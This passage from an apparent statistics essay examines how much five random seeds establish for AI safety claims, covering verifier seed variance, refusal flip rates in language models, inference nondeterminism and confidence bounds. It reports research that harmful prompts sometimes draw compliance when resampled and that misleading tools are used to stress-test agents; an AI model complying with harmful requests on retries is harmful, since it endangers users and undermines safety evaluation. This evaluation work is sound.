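| Proposed changes | The changes that reach the gate | A claim about the gate on one starting system |
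| A verifier's search for a proof | The order in which it tries possibilities | A claim that it finds the proof reliably |
| A language model's answers | The words that the model picks | A claim about how consistently one model behaves |

One command often controls several of these. Scrivens seeds a random number generator that NumPy, a numerical library for Python, shares across a whole program. Each part of the program takes the next numbers in the sequence, so if an early part draws one extra number, every later draw changes.

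Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, shows how this can spoil a comparison. Two methods for scheduling computer jobs may use random numbers at different rates, so they can end up with different jobs to schedule even under the same seed. The remedy is to generate the jobs once per seed, use them for both methods, and give each method a separate generator for its own random choices. The separate seed for Scrivens's 100 scenarios similarly keeps them the same however many random numbers the rest of the program uses.

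### What the five seeds changed in the robot experiments

Scrivens reports n=5 without stating what differed between the five runs. The published numbers answer only part of the question.

| Part of the experiment | Under a new seed |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes | Almost certainly new |
| Search through 5,000 random networks for a starting controller | Not stated, probably not repeated for directed improvement |
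| 250 random changes used to estimate L | Not stated |
| 50 more changes for the same estimate, each to a single parameter | Not stated |
| Scenarios | Apparently fixed, since they have their own seed |
| The oracle's internal randomness | Fixed |
| Simulator, definition of unsafe, safety factor of 2.5, code | Fixed, since none of them depends on a random draw |

The directed improvement results suggest that all five runs started from the same controller. Scrivens gives a starting score of 0.2287 with no spread and a final score of 0.2355 ± 0.0005. Five separate searches would almost certainly have found controllers with different starting scores. The reported gain of 2.95% ± 0.23% also fits a common start, because practically all of its spread comes from the final scores (0.0005/0.2287 is about 0.22%). Reacher with obstacles looks similar, since five different controllers would be unlikely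 to all gain within a few hundredths of 3.21. A shared starting point may therefore partly explain why the gains vary so little across seeds.

The ball construction provides no such clue. Its step size of 0.00033 matches 0.7 × r/√240, so the program may calculate the step from the radius. If it does, every seed would give 500 acceptances out of 500, regardless of its starting controller and radius.

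The choice of starting controller can matter a lot. For robot controllers with 240 parameters, the radius was 0.007 in ball construction, 0.040 in directed improvement and 0.050 in the first link of the chain that Scrivens prints. The smallest and largest radii had similar margins (0.326 and 0.357), so nearly all the difference between them comes from L, which was 44.6 for the smallest and about 7.2 for the largest. Either the two controllers really differ that much in sensitivity, or the difference comes from the samples used to estimate L. Repeating the estimate for one controller under five seeds would help show which explanation is right.

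If the controller and the value of L stayed the same across the five seeds, all 2,500 proposals in ball construction tested the same ball. More proposals inside that ball can't show how often the construction goes wrong, which matters to a developer who has to build a new ball around a different system. The tests on seven networks of different sizes are better evidence about the construction, even without repeated seeds, because each used a new ball.

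Scrivens separately varied two of the fixed settings, the number of scenarios (from 10 to 200) and the safety factor (from 1 to 4). Every controller tested inside the ball was safe at every setting, including a safety factor of 1, which leaves no allowance for directions the sample missed. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer a factor of 2.5.

### Ten networks from one recipe

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how verification results vary when only the training seed changes. They trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and stopped training each one once it classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. They tested each network on 100 test images with α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. For each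 image, the verifier had five minutes to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε could not alter the network's answer. Certified robustness is the percentage of images for which it succeeded.

The ten accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A network one standard deviation below that average would have proofs for about 25 of the 100 images, and a network one standard deviation above it would have proofs for about 83, although the two would be almost equally accurate.

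Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that had to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training at 84% accuracy, and the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.198 points.

| Images | ε | Average certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation over ten seeds | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
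| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Training stopped at a set accuracy, so the networks were almost certain to have similar accuracies. This partly explains why accuracy varied so much less than certified robustness. The variation in certified robustness on MNIST is still very large. Some of it may reflect how hard each network is to analyse rather than how easily it is fooled, because an image also counts as uncertified if the analysis reaches its five-minute limit.

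A certificate is a theorem about one network's weights. Training again with the same data and settings but a new seed produces different weights, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. A researcher who trains one network and certifies 83 of 100 images has therefore established very little about the training method, since the next network might have only 25 certified.

This complicates research that compares training methods by how much a verifier can prove about the trained models. Le and Cao collected 11 papers on improving certified robustness, whose largest reported gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none gave a confidence interval. The largest observed spread on each dataset exceeds all 11 gains. For MNIST, a chi-square test gives very strong evidence that the true spread is above 9.85 (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³). For Mars, the test supports a true spread above 8.5, the second-largest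 gain (p = 0.046), but the evidence that it exceeds 9.85 is weak (p = 0.17).

The Mars comparison is weaker than it looks because the spread of 11.8 points comes from just one of six values of ε. At the other five, the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is smaller than five of the 11 gains, and a p-value of 0.046 isn't convincing for the largest of six results. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, whereas many of the 11 papers use methods designed to make certification easier, and networks trained that way may vary less between seeds. Finding out would have required repeating those papers' training runs.

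A developer could also train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Those proofs are valid however the network was chosen, but it may not have the most proofs on other images. Le and Cao tested this by splitting the 100 images into two halves and correlating the ten networks' results on each half. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so they conclude that a lucky seed can't be relied on to stay ahead.

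Most of the Mars networks may have had little lead to begin with. If each image were an independent draw, the random selection of 100 images would alone produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Most of the Mars figures are close to that, while the MNIST figures are far above it. Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation well. An approximate 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from −0.4 to 0.8.

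Training seeds affect the safety of language models too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three versions of a training recipe for the open model Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, but one measure of how often the model refused harmless requests differed by as much as 8 points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which changing the seed for fine-tuning on harmless data changed a model's overall harmfulness.

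### One model, twenty answers

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the program running it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A new sampling seed can change the random picks, but the model stays the same.

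In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt flips if its answers do not all get the same label.

| Percentage of prompts that flip over five seeds | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
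|---|---|---|---|---|
| At temperature 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| At temperature 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| At temperature 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| At temperature 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Across all 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. Many flips were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Agreement also varied by topic. For 89% of 112 requests about copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while this happened for none of 15 requests about self-harm.

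Safety tests often ask each question only once. Larsen checked how often the label from a single answer matched the majority label over all 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a question, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. A single answer matched 92.5% of the time, the majority of five answers 96.3%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority of five answers, a single answer matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.

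These percentages are somewhat inflated because the answers being tested also count towards the majority. They can also mislead anyone who wants to know whether a model *ever* complies. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is refusal, and a test that samples one refusal counts as correct. Larsen found at least one compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. In the median case among those 454, someone who repeated the request could expect compliance by the second attempt.

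The four models are small, and Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more are as inconsistent. The flip rates therefore shouldn't be applied to the much larger systems that companies now deploy.

The instructions given to the judge are another source of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) evaluated larger models using a single judge with 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Much of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure. Changing the sampling seed doesn't change these instructions, so all five seeds could give similar rates even if another wording would have doubled them.

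### Same seed, different result

Between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label across Larsen's five runs at temperature 0. The sampling seeds can't have caused these changes, because greedy decoding makes no random choices and the runs should have been identical.

The judge caused some of these flips. Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same answer differently each time. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled the answers to 9 of them inconsistently, so it caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. Llama gave five identical answers to 643 prompts, and the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of them.

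But the models' answers changed as well. Llama gave exactly the same answer on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 on only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference this small can change which word a model picks when the top two have nearly equal scores. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

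Rounding alone would produce the same error every time, so something must also change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation to batching. A server handles several requests together to save time, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The answer to one request can therefore depend on which other requests arrive with it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also changed with the number and type of graphics processors, even under the same seed and greedy decoding. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers can remove this variation, but doing so makes the system somewhat slower.

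Changing the seed may have little effect on an overall safety score. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical between runs, but the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and the main measure of harm moved by 0.01 to 0.06. So an average over many prompts can be fairly stable even when the verdict on a particular prompt isn't.

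Time limits can also make runs with the same seed give different results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, tested programs that design RNA molecules to fold into given shapes. Each search ran for a fixed number of seconds, so it got less done when the computer was busy. With the same nominal settings, the search called one folding predictor about 87 times per target in one set of runs and 131 times in another. The programs also used a library with its own random generator, which the seed didn't control.

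For the main program, runs under the same seed had a standard deviation of 2.04 successes out of 60. The two methods that Chen and colleagues wanted to compare differed by only 2.87. They fixed the problem by limiting each run by steps instead of seconds and by seeding the second generator. On a heavily loaded computer, repeated runs then matched exactly on all four targets they checked for each program. Before the fix, one program had matched on one target and the other on none.

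Le and Cao's verifier also had a time limit, so it might certify fewer images for the same network on a slower computer. They also cite the 2025 verification competition, where the same verification gave different results on different hardware because of rounding.

These effects are probably small in Scrivens's robot experiments, where the oracle simulates a fixed number of steps. That is less certain in the language model experiment, where the oracle gives ten prompts to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that so rarely gave the same answer twice in Larsen's tests. Scrivens describes all the oracles as deterministic but doesn't state how this model generates its answers. The answers may have been more stable than in Larsen's tests, which processed prompts in batches of 32. Running the oracle twice on the same saved model would have checked this directly.

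### What n=5 counts

Krishnamachari advises researchers to decide what counts as one independent observation before they calculate anything. Suppose someone simulates a computer network once and records the delays of a million data packets. All the packets share one network layout and one seed, so the sample size for a claim about such networks in general is one. Counting each packet as a separate observation would make the result look far more precise than it is.

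The same applies to Scrivens's 2,500 accepted changes if they all come from one ball. They are 2,500 observations for a claim about the changes this program proposes inside that ball, but only one observation for a claim about building balls. Reporting n=5 doesn't show which claim the runs support, because five seeds could mean five newly built balls or five batches of proposals in the same ball. In a language model test at temperature 0, five seeds could mean that nothing was redrawn.

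An author can clear this up with a sentence such as "Each seed repeats the search for a controller, the estimate of L and the proposals, but the 100 scenarios stay the same."

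## How much five runs without a failure prove

Suppose a paper explains what each seed redraws and reports five runs without a failure. The seed-level failure rate, p, is the share of runs that would fail if someone repeated the experiment with many more seeds. A short calculation gives the largest p that is still plausible after five runs without a failure.

### The bound and the rule of three

If a share p of all seeds fails, a randomly chosen seed is clean with probability 1 − p, and five such seeds are all clean with probability (1 − p)⁵. Researchers conventionally rule out every p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

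(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

If five seeds run without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. An experiment that fails on 45% of seeds would pass a five-seed check about one time in twenty.

As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use, not the probability that p is below 45%. Some software gives an upper limit of 52% for the same five runs because it calculates a two-sided interval, which uses a 2.5% cutoff at each end instead of 5% at one end.

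For larger numbers of runs there is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n clean runs give a bound of about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in a paper titled *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery. None of the published series of appendix and gallbladder operations that Eypasch selected reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The limit of 12 in 100 corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, five times the number of runs in a typical seed check. Eypasch recommends the rule only for more than 30 cases. For five runs,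 it gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

| Share of seeds that fail | Chance that five seeds expose the fault | Clean seeds needed to rule out this share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Running five seeds will probably reveal a fault that affects most seeds, but will usually miss one that affects one in twenty. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds for experiments in general and calls thirty comfortable. Ten clean runs would still leave open a failure rate of up to 26%, and thirty would leave open a rate of up to 9.5%.

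Four of Scrivens's five repeated experiments had no failures. Pooling their twenty runs would lower the bound to 14%, but it would also mean selecting the sample by its results, because it leaves out the one experiment that had failures, the chains with obstacles. The four experiments also test different things, so a low average failure rate could hide a high rate in one of them.

### What the seeds are a sample of

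All of these figures are based on the assumption that the seeds are independent draws from a defined population. Scrivens sets the seed with a NumPy function that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The failure rate p is the share of those seeds on which the program would show a failure with this code and these settings.

Few authors draw their seeds at random from that range; they tend to use 0 to 4, or 42 and a few other favourites. This is usually harmless as long as the author picks the seeds without knowing their results, because a good generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated sequences. A common way to break this condition is to develop a program under seed 42, fix bugs until that run passes, and then count it as one of the five. Only four of the runs are then new evidence, and the bound rises to 53%.

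The population also covers only what the seed redraws, so an error that every seed shares doesn't show up in p at all.

### Counting checks instead of runs

A run usually contains many checks, and counting checks instead of runs gives a much tighter limit on the failure rate. In Scrivens's ball construction, each of the five runs accepted 500 changes, and none was unsafe. If these are 2,500 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2,500, or 0.12%, on the failure rate per accepted change.

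If the checks really are independent, 0.12% per change and 45% per run express the same evidence in different units. At a failure rate of 0.12% per change, a run of 500 changes has a 1 − 0.9988⁵⁰⁰ = 45% chance of containing at least one failure. Pooling the checks therefore gives a developer more information about a single change without adding any about a whole run.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* pools its trials reasonably. It tests whether a language model picks a suitable software tool for a user's request when other publishers have added misleading tools to the list. Each trial draws a new request and lasts up to ten rounds, and in each round a generator writes new misleading tools based on the model's previous choice. A trial succeeds only if the model chooses well in every round. The paper combines 200 trials from each of five seeds into one sample of 1,000.

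The rounds within a trial depend on one another, so the paper counts each trial of up to 10,000 rounds as one observation. The generator starts afresh for every trial, so no information passes between trials. Many trials failed, so the paper reports upper limits on the success rate, which were about 20% in the two hardest tests. If all 1,000 trials had succeeded, the same method would have given an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate.

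Comparing the results for individual seeds helps check whether the trials can be pooled. If the trials are independent, the five success rates should differ only as much as random samples of 200 do. In one of the two hardest tests, the rates were 13%, 18%, 18%, 20% and 21%. Their standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points, close to the 2.7 expected by chance. In the other four tests, the rates differed less than expected, and in two of these the spread was only about a third of the expected size. This may be because different seeds drew many of the same requests, in which case the 1,000 trials contain somewhat less information about new requests than their number suggests.

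### When failures come in clusters

Pooling overstates the evidence when checks in the same run tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose each seed produces a new ball, and the program occasionally estimates L too low. When it does, the ball for that run is too large and many of the accepted changes may be unsafe, while the other runs contain no failures. Five runs then give only five chances to get a ball that is too large, however many changes each run tests.

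Statisticians measure this tendency by the within-run correlation, ρ. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second check in a run fails, given that one check in that run has failed. With m checks in each run, dividing the total number of checks by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

gives the number of independent trials that would contain about as much information. For m = 500 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, and the 2,500 checks are worth about 96.

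| Within-run correlation ρ | Effective trials | Upper bound on failures per check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 417 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 96 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 11% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

The bounds in the table are approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. But they show how much even a small correlation reduces the benefit of many checks. Making the runs longer hardly helps. With five runs and ρ = 0.05, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 5/0.05 = 100, even if each run contains a million checks. Adding forty-five more runs of 500 checks each would raise it to about 960.

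ρ measures how failures cluster, so it can't be estimated from runs without any failures. Scrivens's one experiment with failures suggests that clustering is a concern. At least six false acceptances occurred in a single seed, which would have a probability below 1 in 500 if failures were spread randomly across the five seeds.

For the ball construction, the 0.12% bound therefore holds only if all five seeds used the same ball and drew their proposals independently. If each seed built its own ball, the bound depends on the correlation and could be any value in the table.

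### Doubting that the tests are independent

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this problem for decades, because a nuclear or aviation regulator often has little evidence except a long series of failure-free tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who believes the tests are independent but isn't certain. Their example uses a target from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where a safety system should fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

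Salako and Zhao imagine an assessor who allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. They calculate the lowest confidence in meeting the target that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As tests without a failure accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

More good results can eventually make someone less confident in a system. If a system fails independently at any rate above zero, even one that meets the target, it will almost certainly fail somewhere in a long enough series of tests. But if it has a 1% chance of failing the first test and every later result matches the first, it has a 99% chance of passing a million tests. A very long clean record therefore favours the explanation that the results are correlated, and in the worst case a system with correlated results is also a bad one.

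This is a worst case, not a forecast, and the decline depends on the example's starting beliefs, which give no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. An assessor might reject that assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that confidence can keep growing if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also pass every test.

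The assessor still has to rule out other explanations for the absence of failures, such as test inputs that were all easy or a test generator that systematically misses the region where failures occur. Scrivens's ball construction gives some reason to worry about a missed region, since its proposals left the outer part of the ball untested.

### Why no test record reaches zero

Even in the best case, the bound on failures per accepted change is 0.12%, and at that rate a system that accepts 10,000 changes would accept about 12 unsafe ones. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, Scrivens would need about 30,000 clean checks, which the oracle could finish in under four hours for the robot. No finite number of clean checks can lower the bound to zero, so they can't establish that a gate never accepts an unsafe change.

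*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar point about software that runs continuously. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate and sees the software run for some time without failing, it has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. To reach even odds of a billion failure-free hours, roughly the level required in civil aviation, the observer would need to watch it work for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Much the same is true of seeds. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, then after five clean runs the chance that the next five are also clean is 6/11, or about 55%.

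### Starting from the belief that the gate may never fail

These calculations ignore the proof behind the Lipschitz ball, which is a serious reason to think that the gate never fails. A fair assessment should take the proof into account. Bayesian statistics does this by giving each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and then raising or lowering it according to how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

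Suppose you give a probability of one half to "this experiment never fails on any seed" and spread the other half evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100%. If the experiment never fails, five clean runs are certain. If it has an unknown failure rate, the chance of five clean runs is the average of (1 − p)⁵ over all values of p, which is 1/6. Your belief that it never fails should therefore rise to

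0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/6) = 6/7, or 86%.

Most of the apparently strong support from these five runs comes from ruling out failure rates that nobody suspected. Half of the spread-out probability was on failure rates above 50%, and an author would usually have noticed a gate that failed that often long before writing a paper. The realistic worry is a rare failure, and five runs without a failure are much weaker evidence against that.

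| If the experiment can fail, it fails on | Chance of five clean runs | Belief in "never fails" after five clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown share of seeds, all shares equally likely | 17% | 86% | 18 |
| 20% of seeds | 33% | 75% | 14 |
| 5% of seeds | 77% | 56% | 58 |
| 1% of seeds | 95% | 51% | 293 |

If the only alternative is a 5% failure rate, five clean runs are likely under both hypotheses, so they raise belief in the safety claim only from 50% to 56%.

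The result also depends heavily on initially giving "never fails" a probability of one half. If the probability that the failure rate is exactly zero starts at zero, it stays there however many clean runs follow. The fraction 6/7 appears in that case too, which can cause confusion. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, with no extra probability on zero, the expected chance of success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6/7 for n = 5. Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to software development methods that have always worked so far. After five successes, it gives an 86% chance that the next attempt succeeds, which is a much weaker claim than an 86% chance that no attempt will ever fail.

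### Which prior to use

Statisticians disagree about how to choose a prior when there are no failures, and even priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. After five clean runs, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 14%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. It also concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", warning that deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire in further calculations.

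Assessors of safety-critical software often prefer to be conservative. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) look for the lowest probability of future operation without failure across a collection of Bayesian inference problems, rather than relying on one prior.

The same idea works for seeds. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance to "never fails" and has no opinion about how often the experiment fails otherwise. Whatever the missing opinion might be, after five clean runs:

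- the chance that the next run is clean is at least 95%
- the chance that the next five are all clean is at least 83%
- the chance that the next hundred are all clean is at least 56%.

For the next run, the worst case is an experiment that fails on about 21% of seeds. Such failures are common enough to matter soon, but rare enough that five seeds often miss them. If the assessor already had good reason to give "never fails" a 50% chance, five clean runs are fairly reassuring about the next few runs, but much less reassuring about a long deployment.

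I would usually expect an assessor to report both a candid answer and a conservative one. The candid answer is more useful for weighing benefits and drawbacks, and the conservative one shows how much of the conclusion depends on opinion.

### Where the initial belief comes from

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "possibly perfect" if it may be free of every fault that could cause a critical failure, however long it runs. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which has two systems that can each shut it down. One depends on about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults. The other is hardwired and much simpler, so such a claim was at least conceivable.

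Littlewood and Rushby show that the chance of the complex system and the simple one both failing on the same demand is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000. The multiplication works because the 1% is a probability of imperfection, not a failure rate. Multiplying two failure rates is usually wrong, since both systems may fail on the same difficult demands.

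Evidence for perfection can include a formal specification that captures what matters, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that efforts to avoid faults and prove their absence support a claim about the probability of perfection, but not about any particular failure rate above zero. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test whether confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions that it will run without failure. Counting failures wouldn't work, because software of the required quality shouldn't have any.

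The ball verifier suits this approach because it is a very simple program with a proof. A reader who has checked the proof, the code and the bound on L might reasonably start out 95% confident that the gate never fails on its operating domain. If the alternative is a fault that affects 5% of seeds, five clean runs raise that confidence to 96%. A reader who starts at 20%, perhaps because L is only an estimate, ends at 24%.

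## How precisely five seeds measure an average gain

Five runs can measure an average gain quite precisely, even though five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. A clean run looks the same whether the experiment never fails or fails on one seed in twenty. But if five measured gains lie close together and far from zero, chance is a poor explanation for them. On Reacher without obstacles, Scrivens's five gains averaged 4.31 with a standard deviation of 0.08. No value in a sample of five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the average, so the gain on every seed must have been more than 4.1.

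### The interval for five runs

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average is

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation across the runs and n is the number of runs. The quantity s/√n is the standard error, which measures how far an average of n runs typically lies from the true average. For large n, the multiplier t is 1.96, the value for a normal distribution. For five runs it is 2.776, because s is itself an estimate from only five numbers and often comes out too small. The larger multiplier comes from Student's t distribution.

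For Reacher, the standard error is 0.08/√5 = 0.0358. Multiplying by 2.776 gives 0.099, so the interval runs from 4.21 to 4.41. Scrivens reports 4.24 to 4.38, which matches a multiplier of 1.96.

| Experiment | Gain ± standard deviation | Reported interval | Using 1.96 | Using 2.776 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed improvement, robot (%) | 2.95 ± 0.23 | 2.73 to 3.17 | 2.75 to 3.15 | 2.66 to 3.24 |
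| Ball chaining, robot (%) | 10.4 ± 0.4 | 10.1 to 10.7 | 10.05 to 10.75 | 9.90 to 10.90 |
| Ball chaining, Reacher | 4.31 ± 0.08 | 4.24 to 4.38 | 4.24 to 4.38 | 4.21 to 4.41 |
| Ball chaining, Reacher with obstacles | 3.21 ± 0.02 | 3.19 to 3.23 | 3.19 to 3.23 | 3.19 to 3.23 |

Rounding makes two of the rows harder to interpret. For ball chaining on the robot, a multiplier of 1.96 reproduces the reported interval if the unrounded standard deviation was close to 0.35, but 2.776 can't reproduce it for any standard deviation that rounds to 0.4. With obstacles, both multipliers give the same interval to two decimals.

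The interval for directed improvement matches neither multiplier. Its width implies a multiplier of about 2.14, or between 2.04 and 2.24 after allowing for rounding. Using 1.96 but dividing by √4 instead of √5 would give a result in that range, although Scrivens doesn't explain the calculation.

A 95% interval computed from five runs with the multiplier 1.96 is too narrow. If the gains follow a normal distribution, such intervals contain the true average only about 88% of the time. Krishnamachari recommends the t multiplier for samples of fewer than about 30 runs.

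Here the correction does not change the conclusion that the average gains are positive. Even the least certain of the four gains, directed improvement, is about 29 standard errors above zero. However, the intervals account only for what the seeds varied, which may not include the starting controller.

The t multiplier also relies on the gains being roughly normally distributed. *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals* (Owen, 2025) derives an approximate formula for the error when they aren't. Switching from 1.96 to t removes the error that occurs even with normal data, but not the error caused by a lopsided distribution. For the exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the formula implies that a t interval from 50 observations contains the true average about 93% of the time. The approximation is too rough to use for five runs, where the error would probably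 be larger.

### What five similar results can hide

The standard deviation from five runs is much less certain than the average. For normally distributed gains, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one, so the true value for Reacher, where the observed one is 0.08, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23. The t multiplier already accounts for this uncertainty in the interval for the average, but nothing corrects for it when a reader takes "± 0.08" as a measure of how consistent the method is.

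Very small samples can also make the seed look unimportant when it isn't. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that an AI agent writes to itself, estimated the within-run correlation for one measure at 0.17 from three seeds and 0.64 from 44 seeds.

A developer may care more about the next run than about the average. The interval for one new run is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

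which for Reacher gives 4.07 to 4.55. This is about two and a half times as wide as the interval for the average, because a single run has its own variation on top of the uncertainty in the average.

A similar result holds without a normal distribution. If six runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their results is equally likely, the sixth has a one in six chance of being the worst of the six (ignoring ties). This doesn't show how much worse it would be. If the first five gains are between 4.1 and 4.5, a new worst result might be 4.0 and hardly matter, or it might be the first run in which training collapses.

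Suppose that 5% of seeds end with no gain and the rest behave like the five that Scrivens ran. There would be a 77% chance that none of five runs failed, and Scrivens would then typically report something like 4.31 ± 0.08. But the true average would be 0.95 × 4.31 = 4.09, which lies outside the interval of 4.21 to 4.41. The interval assumes that gains are normally distributed, which would be false here, and changing the multiplier would not fix that. Still, the reported average would be only about 5% too high, whereas a claim that the method always produces a gain would be false. This is the main reason to trust five seeds more for a large average gain than for a claim about every run.

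Such collapses do occur. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran the learning algorithm DQN 250 times at each of several settings, and some of the score distributions had long tails or two separate peaks. At one setting in a simulated moon landing task, a researcher who ran three seeds would most likely have reported the average of the good runs and missed the instability.

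### Why five wins out of five are not significant

Some researchers prefer a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. A common choice is the sign-flip test, which *Multiple testing* (2026) traces to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. Fisher applied it to paired measurements collected by Charles Darwin. For two methods run on the same five seeds, it works like this:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each seed, which gives five differences.
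2. Assume that the methods are equally good, so that each difference was as likely to come out with the opposite sign.
3. Flip the signs in every possible way, which gives 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and calculate the average for each.
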